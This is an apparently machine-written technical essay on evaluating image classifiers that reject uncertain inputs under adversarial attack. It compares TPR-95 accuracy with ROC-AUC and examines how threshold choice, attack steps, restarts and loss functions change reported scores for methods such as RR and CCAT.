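The rule "keep 95% of correctly classified inputs" doesn't specify which inputs to use. A tester could set a new threshold on each batch of attacked images, or set one threshold on clean images and use it throughout. In the invented test, the threshold set on the attacked images was 0.4 and gave an accuracy of 57.6%. Keeping 95% of the correctly classified clean images means keeping 38 of 40, which puts the threshold at 0.6. The system then accepts 13 correctly classified attacked images and 6 misclassified ones, for an accuracy of 68.4%. This is nearly 11 points higher with the same classifier, attack and scores.

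Pang and colleagues don't say which they did, and the evaluation commands published with their code don't settle it. One clue is that rejection lowers the standard network's accuracy under attack from 0.22% to 0.18%. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 0.22% is 22 correct predictions. A threshold that rejects at most 5% of those 22 can reject only one. Even if the rejector then accepted all 9,978 mistakes, the accuracy would still be 21/9,999, or 0.21%, above the reported 0.18%.

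The formula supports the same conclusion. The ratio $f/t$ is 1.22, and $f$ can't be more than 1, so $t$ is at most about 0.82, or 18 of the 22 correct predictions, which is well below 95%. So the threshold apparently came from other inputs, most plausibly the clean images or a pool of clean and attacked ones. This inference rests on a very small count, and it would not hold if the two accuracies came from separate runs of the attack. It also covers only the preliminary experiment, though Pang and colleagues probably set thresholds the same way in the main test.

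If the threshold was set on clean images, the "95%" applies only to them. Under attack, the rejector could accept a much smaller share of correct predictions. An attack that fails to change a correct label usually still lowers the probability of the true class, which is the model's confidence in that prediction. More correct predictions will therefore fall below the threshold.

The ratio of 0.86 for the adversarially trained network doesn't depend on $t$, but the number of refusals does. The system answers about 89% of the attacked images if $t$ is 0.95, and about 70% if $t$ is 0.75. TPR-95 accuracy is 57.23% in both cases, so an operator would also want to know $t$.

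In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, the paper that introduced CCAT, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) hold out the last 1,000 test images and set the threshold on the clean ones that are correctly classified. They keep 99% of those instead of 95%, because they consider it unacceptable to refuse a significant fraction of correct answers on clean images. For a classifier that gets 8,500 of 10,000 clean images right, keeping 99% means refusing about 85 correct answers, and keeping 95% means refusing 425. Their results improved only slightly when they tried 98% and 95%.

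Setting the threshold on clean images is closer to real use, because an operator has to choose one threshold for all attacks before knowing what kind will arrive. The held-out set does make the threshold less precise. If the classifier gets about 850 of the 1,000 images right, the eight or nine with the lowest scores determine the threshold, so a different thousand images could move it noticeably.

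Other papers also use clean images but count rejections differently. *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* sets its operating point where the system wrongly rejects 10% of clean images. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* allows at most 10% of all clean images to be both correctly classified and rejected. If the system classifies 8,500 of 10,000 clean images correctly, it may therefore reject up to 1,000 of those 8,500, or nearly 12%. A 90% true positive rate would allow it to reject only 850.

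### Is a lead of 0.91 points large?

Pang and colleagues report a TPR-95 accuracy of 58.21% for RR and 57.30% for confidence, using PGD-based adversarial training and the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. RR leads by 0.91 points, or roughly 80 to 90 images.

Part of the 0.91-point lead could be luck in which images are in the test set. A percentage $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.5 points for 58% of 10,000 images, and slightly more once the refused images are excluded. If the two results came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.7 points, and a lead of 0.91 would be unremarkable. But both systems are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and the standard error of the difference is probably smaller than 0.7 points. Calculating it would require the results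 for each image.

Training adds another source of random variation, which a larger test set would not reduce. RR trains its correction together with the classifier, so the comparison involves two separately trained networks, whose scores can differ by a fraction of a point just because training started from different random numbers. The results table gives one number per entry, with no error bars or spread over repeated training runs. Zhu and colleagues print a ± value next to their results.

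Two results in the paper hint at the size of this variation. On clean images, rejecting on confidence gives 87.39% in the preliminary experiment and 86.52% in the main one, both with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The 0.87-point gap is nearly as large as RR's lead. It may not be due to chance alone, since Pang and colleagues don't name the training method used in the preliminary experiment, and the settings may have differed.

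RR's lead could also come from the classifier rather than the rejector. If the network in the confidence entry had a base accuracy of 53.58%, as in the preliminary experiment, then by the formula a network with a base accuracy 0.93 points higher would produce the entire lead with no improvement in sorting. And if the thresholds came from clean images, RR might reject more images of both kinds under attack and so score higher on the rest.

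There is better evidence for RR in the consistency of the results. Pang and colleagues compare it with confidence under three training methods, each on clean images and under three attack limits:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | $\ell_2$ 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-based | +0.39 | +0.91 | +0.55 | +1.14 |
| TRADES | +0.40 | +0.90 | +0.51 | +1.09 |
| CCAT | +1.68 | +2.21 | +2.90 | +0.91 |

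RR leads in all twelve comparisons, but they aren't independent, because the four results in each row come from the same pair of networks. If RR had an even chance of leading in each of the three pairs, it would lead in all three one time in eight, compared with one in 4,096 for twelve independent comparisons. The size of the CCAT leads is more persuasive than the count. On clean images the lead is 1.68 points and the standard error is about 0.25, so luck in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it.

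To show that R-Con is a better score than confidence, a tester would have to compare the two on the same trained network. Even a real lead wouldn't show this by itself, because it could come from what the extra training did to the classifier. That would be the case if plain confidence did as well as R-Con on the network trained with RR.

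## What ROC-AUC measures

ROC-AUC measures how reliably the rejector's scores rank correctly classified inputs above misclassified ones. It covers every threshold and does not measure how often the classifier is right, whereas TPR-95 accuracy measures the classifier and the rejector together at a single threshold.

### From a moving threshold to an area

In a small example, a classifier labels four of seven inputs correctly and three wrongly. The rejector gives the correctly labeled inputs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the others 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The threshold starts high enough that the rejector refuses everything, then drops past one score at a time. Each step gives a true positive rate (the share of correct predictions accepted) and a false positive rate (the share of wrong predictions accepted).

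| Threshold | Newly accepted input | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | right | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | right | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | right | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | right | 4/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 4/4 | 3/3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate, on the vertical axis, against the false positive rate. Each correct prediction moves the curve up by 1/4, and each wrong one moves it right by 1/3. ROC-AUC, or AUC for short, is the area under this curve. Here the curve moves right three times, at heights of 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4, so the area is

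$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{4}\right) = 0.75 .$$

The same number comes from counting pairs. When the curve moves right for a wrong prediction, its height is the share of correct predictions that score higher. Two of the four correct predictions beat the 0.7, three beat the 0.5 and all four beat the 0.3. That makes 9 of the 12 possible pairs, or 0.75. In general, with $n_+$ correct predictions scoring $s_i$ and $n_-$ wrong ones scoring $r_j$,

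$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i=1}^{n_+} \sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = r_j] \right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The half for ties also follows from the curve. If a right and a wrong prediction have the same score, the threshold lets both in together, so the curve runs diagonally and half of that corner lies under it.

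Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the score ranks more pairs of inputs wrongly than correctly. GDA had an AUC of 0.461 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and would have reached 0.539 by rejecting high scores and accepting low ones.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all seven scores in the example would leave it at 0.75. Testers can therefore compare rejectors whose scores measure different things, such as KD, which measures a density, and R-Con, which estimates a probability. They can also call either the correct predictions or the mistakes "positive" without changing the AUC, as long as they reverse the direction of the score to match, because a correct prediction has higher certainty than a mistake exactly when the mistake has higher uncertainty.

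### Two comparisons with one name

Researchers use "AUC" for two different comparisons. One is between correctly classified and misclassified inputs from the same set. The other is between clean and attacked inputs, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

Pang and colleagues use AUC to measure how well a rejector separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions, rather than attacked images from clean ones. For RR with PGD-based adversarial training, they report an AUC of 0.861 on clean images alone, which measures how well RR detects the classifier's ordinary mistakes. An AUC for separating attacked images from clean ones could not be computed on this set because it contains no attacked images.

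For ROC-AUC, Stutz and colleagues use clean images that the classifier labels correctly as positives, and attacked versions of those images that fool it as negatives. They exclude attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly.

The choice can change the result a good deal. In the earlier invented test of 40 images, each scored clean and attacked, the same scores give three different AUCs if images in the same band count as ties:

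| Positives | Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, label right | Attacked, label wrong | 0.74 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.80 |
| Clean, label right | Attacked, label wrong | 0.90 |

The last is the highest because it leaves out the attacked images that the classifier gets right. These are the hardest cases, and their scores lie mostly between those of the other two groups.

A rejector can even be perfect by one definition and poor by another. The earlier classifier is right on 85% of clean images and 55% of attacked ones. A perfect detector of its mistakes, which scores every correct prediction 1 and every mistake 0, has an AUC of 1 for right against wrong but only 0.65 for clean against attacked, because many clean and attacked images have the same score. A perfect detector of attacks, which scores every clean image 1 and every attacked image 0, has an AUC of 1 for clean against attacked,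 but among the attacked images its AUC for right against wrong is 0.5, no better than chance.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise a similar mismatch in research on detecting unusual inputs. The stated purpose of most of that research, they argue, is to catch a classifier's failures, but the tests measure whether a score can tell unusual inputs from ordinary ones. Such a test rewards a method for accepting ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They recommend that anyone who wants to catch a classifier's mistakes should test how well a method detects those mistakes.

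### Equal AUCs, unequal rejectors

An AUC doesn't determine how a rejector performs at any particular threshold. Consider two invented rejectors on a classifier with a base accuracy of 50%:

- Rejector A scores 20% of the wrong predictions above every correct one, and the other 80% below every correct one.
- Rejector B scores 20% of the correct predictions below every wrong one, and the other 80% above every wrong one.

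Each gets exactly 80% of the pairs in the right order, so both have an AUC of 0.8. Now set the threshold to keep 95% of the correct predictions. Rejector A accepts the 20% of mistakes at the top and refuses the rest, which gives a TPR-95 accuracy of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.475}{0.575} \approx 82.6\%.$$

Rejector B can accept the first 80% of correct predictions without letting in any mistakes. To get to 95% it has to reach into the group at the bottom, and every mistake scores above that group, so it accepts them all:

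$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.475}{0.975} \approx 48.7\%.$$

This is worse than having no rejector, because the only answers it refuses are right.

Rejector B is still the better choice if the operator can accept losing 20% of the correct predictions. It then makes no mistakes on the inputs it answers, while Rejector A is right 80% of the time at the same true positive rate. Rejector A's worst errors are at the top of the ranking, where no reasonable threshold will remove them. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) warns of the same problem in malware detectors, where equal AUCs can hide different concentrations of high-confidence errors.

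An AUC below 0.95 does not guarantee that a rejector catches any mistakes at a true positive rate of 95%. For example, a version of Rejector B that puts only 6% of the correct predictions at the bottom has an AUC of 0.94, but it still has to accept every mistake to keep 95% of the correct predictions. The same construction works for any AUC below 0.95. The highest AUC in Pang and colleagues' main results table is 0.909, so none of their AUCs alone guarantees that the rejector catches a single mistake at this threshold. Real scores are unlikely to fall into such separate blocks, and most rejectors with high AUCs in that table also do well on TPR-95 accuracy. But a small difference in AUC is weak evidence of which of two rejectors is better at 95%.

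### What AUC leaves out

Since AUC is a share of pairs, it doesn't depend on how many correct and wrong predictions there are. If we replace each wrong prediction in the seven-input example with three that have the same score, 27 of the 36 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is still 0.75. Base accuracy, however, falls from 4/7 (57%) to 4/13 (31%). TPR-95 accuracy also falls, from 4/6 (67%) to 4/10 (40%). The threshold is 0.4 in both cases, because keeping at least 95% of four correct predictions means keeping all four.

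ATRO and CARL, two of the methods that train a rejector jointly with the classifier, show how much this can matter in practice. Pang and colleagues report these results for them:

| Inputs | AUC, ATRO | AUC, CARL | TPR-95 accuracy, ATRO | TPR-95 accuracy, CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.669 | 0.682 | 73.42 | 85.54 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.654 | 0.539 | 36.04 | 51.67 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 0.644 | 0.516 | 21.37 | 30.41 |
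| $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 0.655 | 0.645 | 41.52 | 65.98 |

At 8/255, ATRO has a much higher AUC than CARL but a much lower TPR-95 accuracy. CARL's rejector is barely better than chance, so its TPR-95 accuracy must come mostly from its classifier. If ATRO's rejector accepts correct predictions at at least as high a rate as incorrect ones, its classifier's base accuracy can't be above 36.04%. The adversarially trained network in the preliminary experiment reached 53.58%, though under a weaker attack.

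The other rows support the same conclusion. On clean images and under the $\ell_2$ limit, the AUCs differ by about 0.01, yet CARL's TPR-95 accuracy is 12 points higher in one case and 24 points higher in the other. A weaker classifier is a much simpler explanation for these gaps, although ROC curves with different shapes could also produce them at equal AUCs, as with Rejectors A and B.

### Worse classifiers can have better AUCs

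Adding copies of the same mistakes leaves AUC unchanged, but a weaker classifier usually makes different mistakes as well. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that lowers a classifier's accuracy may raise its own AUC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Changing the classifier also changes the mistakes that the rejector is tested on. ATRO's 0.654 and CARL's 0.539 come from different sets of mistakes, so the gap between them doesn't show that ATRO's rejector would do better on CARL's classifier.

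Adding two borderline images to the seven inputs shows how this works. A good classifier labels both correctly, and its rejector gives them low scores of 0.45 and 0.35. A weaker classifier mislabels both, and its rejector gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The other seven scores stay the same.

| | Good classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 6/9 (67%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| Pairs in the right order | 11 of 18 | 17 of 20 |
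| AUC | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| TPR-95 accuracy | 6/8 (75%) | 4/6 (67%) |

The weaker classifier has a far better AUC because it has lost two correct predictions that scored below most of the mistakes and gained two mistakes that score below everything else. Users would still prefer the good classifier, which gives six right answers and two wrong ones, while the weaker one gives four right and two wrong.

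A stronger attack can do the same thing to a single classifier, by turning correct predictions with low scores into mistakes with low scores. That may be what happened to SelectiveNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Pang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 under 10-step PGD, rather than the 100-step attack of their main test:

| Inputs | AUC | TPR-95 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
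| Clean | 0.729 | 59.68 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.743 | 33.12 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 0.759 | 19.48 |

AUC rises steadily as the limit grows, while TPR-95 accuracy falls by two thirds. At 16/255, about four of every five answers the system gives are wrong, yet a reader who saw only the AUCs might conclude that it copes better with large changes than with none.

The rise in AUC is modest but probably not an accident of one training run, since a larger network shows the same pattern (0.727, 0.738 and 0.753). But AUC doesn't always rise. On the same CIFAR-100 images and ResNet-18 architecture, RR's AUC falls from 0.837 to 0.767, and on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's own AUC falls from 0.796 to 0.692. Nobody can check whether newly created, easy mistakes explain the difference without the scores of individual images.

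The best setting for a method can also depend on which measure is used to choose it. Pang and colleagues varied the temperature in the part of the loss that trains R-Con. Lowering the temperature pushes the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1. When they lowered it from 1/2 to 1/8, TPR-95 accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 59.11% to 61.12%, but AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.741.

### The dispute over reporting AUC

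Stutz and colleagues leave AUC out of their main results because they are willing to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, so only that end of the ROC curve matters to them. AUC weights the whole curve equally, including thresholds that would reject half of those images.

The tables in their appendix do list AUCs, and these support the decision. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they trained seven versions of CCAT that differ in how quickly the network learns to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original. The version with the highest AUC, 0.74, had an error rate under attack of 43.0% on the inputs it accepted, with the threshold set at a 99% true positive rate. The version with the lowest error rate, 32.8%, had an AUC of only 0.64. Choosing by AUC would have meant choosing the second-worst of the seven. (These error rates include ordinary mistakes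 as well as successful attacks, but on clean images the two versions' error rates differ by only 0.4 points.)

An older dispute concerns whether averaging over thresholds makes sense. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) describes an objection that the statistician David Hand raised in 2009. If an operator knows how serious each type of error is and always picks the threshold that minimises the total loss, averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over possible severities. Hand showed that AUC weights those severities differently for each classifier, which he compared to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres.

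Flach and colleagues reply that the trouble comes from assuming the best threshold every time. They instead pick a test input at random and use its score as the threshold. Applied to a rejector, this means counting how often it then makes a bad decision, either refusing a right answer or accepting a wrong one. If both types of error matter equally on average and base accuracy is 50%, the expected rate of bad decisions is

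$$\frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

This relation is the same for every rejector, so AUC has a consistent meaning as an average. The relation gives 35% for both Rejectors A and B. Neither side disputes the simpler reading of AUC as the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative.

The reply shows that AUC is coherent, but it doesn't answer the complaint of Stutz and colleagues, because no operator picks a threshold at random. An operator who must keep 95% or 99% of correct answers gains nothing from a rejector's good performance at 50%. For the same reason, *If you’re presenting a classifier that detects misalignment and providing metrics*, a forum post on detecting misbehaviour in AI systems, recommends that researchers report detection rates at a few low false-alarm rates.

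AUC is easiest to justify for comparing rejectors rather than deploying one. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) uses it because measures based on accuracy after refusals mix up a classifier's accuracy with its ability to spot its own mistakes. A group of networks that vote together is usually more accurate than a single network, so it tends to score better on such measures even if both are equally good at spotting their mistakes. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also want a summary over many thresholds for developing new methods, since results at one threshold can mislead about a method's general ability. But because AUC alone ignores the classifier's performance, they propose a score that combines AUC with accuracy.

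AUC also needs no threshold, which avoids the question of which inputs Pang and colleagues used to set theirs. And it helps with the doubt about whether RR's lead over plain confidence in TPR-95 accuracy comes from a better classifier. A higher base accuracy alone doesn't raise AUC, and RR leads on AUC as well:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | $\ell_2$ 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
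| PGD-based | +0.004 | +0.008 | +0.020 | +0.013 |
| TRADES | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| CCAT | +0.103 | +0.025 | +0.005 | +0.013 |

All twelve differences favour RR, which makes it more likely that R-Con sorts predictions better than confidence does, but most of them are small. With 10,000 test images, an AUC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.005, and differences between the separately trained networks can also move AUC in either direction. With CCAT, RR's lead of 0.103 on clean images is far too large for the choice of test images to explain, but it shrinks to 0.025 under attack at 8/255.

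## How attack strength changes the scores

TPR-95 accuracy and ROC-AUC both depend on the attack that produced the test images. More steps, more restarts or a better loss help an attacker search the same set of allowed images more thoroughly. A larger limit on how much an image can be changed adds images to that set, so the scores then apply to a different threat model.

Pang and colleagues tested RR on a ResNet-18 with PGD-based adversarial training under all of these attacks:

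| Attack | $\ell_\infty$ limit | TPR-95 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 8/255 | 58.39 |
| PGD-100 | 8/255 | 58.21 |
| PGD-1000 | 8/255 | 57.57 |
| GAMA-PGD | 8/255 | 57.57 |
| Multi-target | 8/255 | 56.18 |
| GAMA-FW | 8/255 | 54.08 |
| PGD-100 | 16/255 | 35.32 |

Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 1,000 lowers RR's score by less than a point. Compared with PGD-100, an attack with a different loss and search method lowers it by up to 4 points, and doubling the perturbation limit lowers it by 23.

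### More steps

A pixel value can cross its allowed range in eight steps of 2/255, so even PGD-10 can reach either end. Going from 10 steps to 100 lowers RR's score by 0.18 points, or about 16 images, and leaves its AUC at 0.776. The next 900 steps lower the score by another 0.64 points and the AUC to 0.773. The larger second drop is slightly odd, since an attack should gain less as it converges, but both drops are small. SelectiveNet and EBD lose 0.58 and 0.92 points between 100 and 1,000 steps.

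Extra steps add little because an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is nearly linear close to a test image. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) computed gradients at a hundred random points around test images and found that, for such networks, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions. If the gradient's signs hardly change between points, PGD moves most pixel values to the edge of their allowed range within a few steps, and later steps change little.

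Other experiments had similar results. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested two adversarially trained detectors of unusual inputs against a PGD variant, and the results barely changed between 100 and 1,000 steps.

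Once the loss has levelled off, more attack steps of the same kind are unlikely to help. This doesn't show that the attack found the worst image or that the classifier is robust. Durgule's adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves but substantially different accuracy under attack.

Some defences do need many more steps. CCAT trains a network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original, and this seems to make the network harder to search. Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT and ordinary adversarial training on SVHN with a version of PGD that raises the confidence in a wrong class, and so works against the rejector too. The table gives the error rate on accepted images, in percent, with the threshold set to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images:

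| Steps | Starting point | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Original image | 38.4 | 4.0 |
| 200 | Original image | 46.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | Original image | 49.9 | 22.8 |
| 2,000 | Original image | 50.1 | 23.3 |
| 2,000 | One random point | 51.8 | 5.2 |

With 200 attack steps, CCAT's measured error is 5.0%, less than a quarter of the error measured with 1,000. The starting point matters just as much. An attack of 2,000 steps from a single random point finds hardly more errors than one of 200 steps from the original image, although the random start works slightly better against ordinary adversarial training.

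An attack's strength also depends on how it takes each step. The attack in the table uses backtracking, which means it takes a step only if the step improves the objective, and otherwise makes the next step smaller. Without backtracking, 300 steps from the original image gave an error of only 2.6% for CCAT. So a step count such as 1,000 doesn't measure strength by itself, and a count that is plenty for one defence may be far too small for another.

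### More restarts

Adding restarts, like adding steps, soon makes little difference to attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Gowal and colleagues attacked a network published by Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was 45.18% under an attack with 20 steps and 10 restarts, and fell only to 44.51% with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, which takes 900 times as many gradient computations.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, restarts matter more. Gowal and colleagues tested a network from Mądry and colleagues that is much less linear around each image, so attacks from different starting points end in different places. Regular PGD with 1,800 restarts lowered the network's accuracy to 88.21%, slightly below the 88.43% from a multi-target attack that used the same number of gradients.

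Restarts may not change which classifier looks more vulnerable when neither has a rejector. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two image network designs with and without three random restarts. The restarts raised the attack's success rate against both designs, but the same one remained more vulnerable.

The measured error depends on both the number of restarts and how the tester combines them. Suppose a system answers ten test images and each of three restarts causes two mistakes, so each restart alone gives an error of 20%. If the tester counts an image as lost when any restart succeeds on it, the combined error is 20% if all three restarts succeed on the same two images, and 60% if they succeed on six different images.

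Stutz and colleagues apply this worst-case rule to each image. They pool all the attacked versions from every attack and restart, and keep the one with the highest confidence. Their SVHN test used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. These are the error rates on accepted images, again at a 99% true positive rate:

| | Best single run | Second-best single run | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|
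| Adversarial training | 52.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| CCAT | 23.6 | 13.7 | 39.1 |

For ordinary adversarial training, one attack run finds nearly all the errors that the full set of attacks finds. For CCAT, pooling the attacks raises the error from 23.6% to 39.1%, so different runs must have succeeded on largely different images. CCAT still has the lower error, but its lead shrinks from 28.5 points to 16.9. Testing every defence with the same single attack would have overstated CCAT's advantage, because one run misses more of CCAT's errors.

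### A different loss

If PGD attacks a picture of a dog using cross-entropy, it lowers the probability of "dog", and the easiest way to do that from a given starting point may be to raise the probability of "cat". But "cat" may never overtake "dog" within the perturbation limit, even though "deer" would if PGD moved in another direction. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a weakness of PGD that random restarts only partly fix.

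Gowal and colleagues show how an attack run can miss a mistake, using an example with a single input value and three classes. Moving the value to the right brings one wrong class's score closer to the true class's, but not past it. Moving it to the left pushes the other wrong class's score past the true class's. A run that starts on the right moves to the right-hand edge and fails, while a run that starts on the left succeeds. Each run has a 50% chance of success, so two runs have a 75% chance of finding the mistake. In a less favourable version, two runs succeed only 25% of the time, so ten runs would still miss the mistake about 24% of the time.

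The multi-target attack avoids the problem by trying each wrong class separately. Let $z_k$ be the network's raw score for class $k$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For a true class $y$ and a target class $t$, the attack maximises

$$z_t - z_y .$$

The classifier is wrong if this difference is positive for any target. In the one-input example, two runs, one for each wrong class, always find the mistake. Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per wrong class, or nine for CIFAR-10, is also enough for any network that is linear within the allowed region, if that region is convex, as the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ regions are.

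In another test, on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, plain PGD with two restarts found a mistake 96.16% of the time when one was possible. The rate dropped to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Robust classifiers tend to leave few wrong classes within reach, so plain PGD does worst on the classifiers that most need careful testing.

The near-linearity of adversarially trained networks explains both results for RR. Extra steps add little because PGD soon converges, while a new loss adds more because it can make PGD converge to a different point. Pang and colleagues' multi-target attack also takes 18 times as many steps as PGD-100 with its restarts. But when Gowal and colleagues compared the two losses using equal numbers of gradients, the multi-target attack still lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network further, to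 44.05% compared with 44.51%.

GAMA, the attack by Sriramanan and colleagues, aims for a similar effect without running through every class. For an original image $x$ and an attacked image $x'$, it maximises

$$\max_{k \ne y} f(x')[k] - f(x')[y] + \lambda\, \lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first two terms are the margin, which is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities. It helps the attack choose a direction early on, then fades out as $\lambda$ falls to zero. GAMA-PGD takes ordinary PGD steps on this loss. GAMA-FW uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which replaces the current change $\delta$ with a weighted average of $\delta$ and a corner of the allowed region:

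$$\delta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\gamma$ sets how far to move.

Sriramanan and colleagues found GAMA-FW stronger when an attack has only 10 steps, and GAMA-PGD stronger when it has 100. Against RR, GAMA-FW lowers TPR-95 accuracy more (to 54.08%, compared with 57.57% for GAMA-PGD). The settings may explain this difference, but the findings don't necessarily contradict each other. TPR-95 accuracy also depends on the scores of the mistakes, so an attack that causes fewer mistakes can still lower it more if the rejector accepts more of them. Pang and colleagues don't report base accuracy under these attacks, so we can't use their results to separate the effect of how many mistakes an attack causes from the effect of how many the rejector accepts.

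No single loss gives the strongest attack on every classifier. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared several losses on a range of defended classifiers. A margin loss was the most reliable on average, but cross-entropy did better on some classifiers. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin loss within one run always beat using either alone.

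### A new loss can reverse the ranking

If a stronger attack lowered every system's score by the same amount, PGD-100 would still rank the systems correctly. It doesn't. These are Pang and colleagues' TPR-95 accuracies at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255:

| Training and rejector | PGD-100 | GAMA-PGD | Multi-target | GAMA-FW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-based, RR | 58.21 | 57.57 | 56.18 | 54.08 |
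| TRADES, RR | 58.52 | 57.93 | 54.83 | 51.48 |
| CCAT, RR | 53.89 | 51.30 | 36.48 | 40.72 |
| CCAT, confidence | 51.68 | 49.78 | 34.21 | 38.01 |
| CARL | 51.67 | 48.49 | 46.17 | 44.78 |

CCAT with RR beats CARL by 2.2 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 9.7 under the multi-target attack, where its score is 17.4 points lower than under PGD-100 and CARL's is only 5.5 lower. A reader who saw only the PGD-100 scores would therefore choose the wrong system for use against a capable attacker.

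The drop probably comes from CCAT's training rather than from RR, since CCAT with plain confidence loses 17.5 points. CCAT trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on attacked images. Such an output gives a high cross-entropy loss because the true class has a low probability, but the rejector can easily reject it. An attack that tries to raise the probability of one wrong class at a time is more likely to find images where that probability is high.

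A smaller reversal occurs at the top of the table, where TRADES with RR leads PGD-based training with RR by 0.31 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 1.35 points under the multi-target attack and by 2.60 under GAMA-FW. The 0.31-point lead is too small to mean much.

Changing the attack's loss affects RR's lead over plain confidence much less than it affects the ranking of training methods. With CCAT, RR leads by 2.21 points under PGD-100 and by 2.27 under the multi-target attack. With TRADES, it leads by 0.90 points under PGD-100 and by 1.14 under the multi-target attack, where confidence scores 53.69%.

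### A larger limit

Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the worst case at the larger limit must be at least as bad. RR's TPR-95 accuracy falls from 58.21% to 35.32%, and nearly all of this comes from the classifier. Pang and colleagues measured the same system's base accuracy under PGD-10 at increasing limits:

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Base accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 54.40 |
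| 16/255 | 33.56 |
| 32/255 | 19.80 |
| 64/255 | 6.71 |
| 128/255 | 0.95 |

The base accuracy of 54.40% and the PGD-10 score of 58.39% imply that RR accepts wrong predictions at 0.85 times the rate at which it accepts right ones. If this ratio had stayed the same at 16/255, RR's score there would have been about 37.3%. The change in the ratio therefore explains at most about 2 of the 23 points lost, and the classifier's extra mistakes explain the rest.

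CCAT with RR drops much less, from 53.89% to 48.02%, and its AUC rises from 0.662 to 0.688. It trails PGD-based training with RR by 4 points at 8/255 but leads by nearly 13 at 16/255, as expected from CCAT's training.

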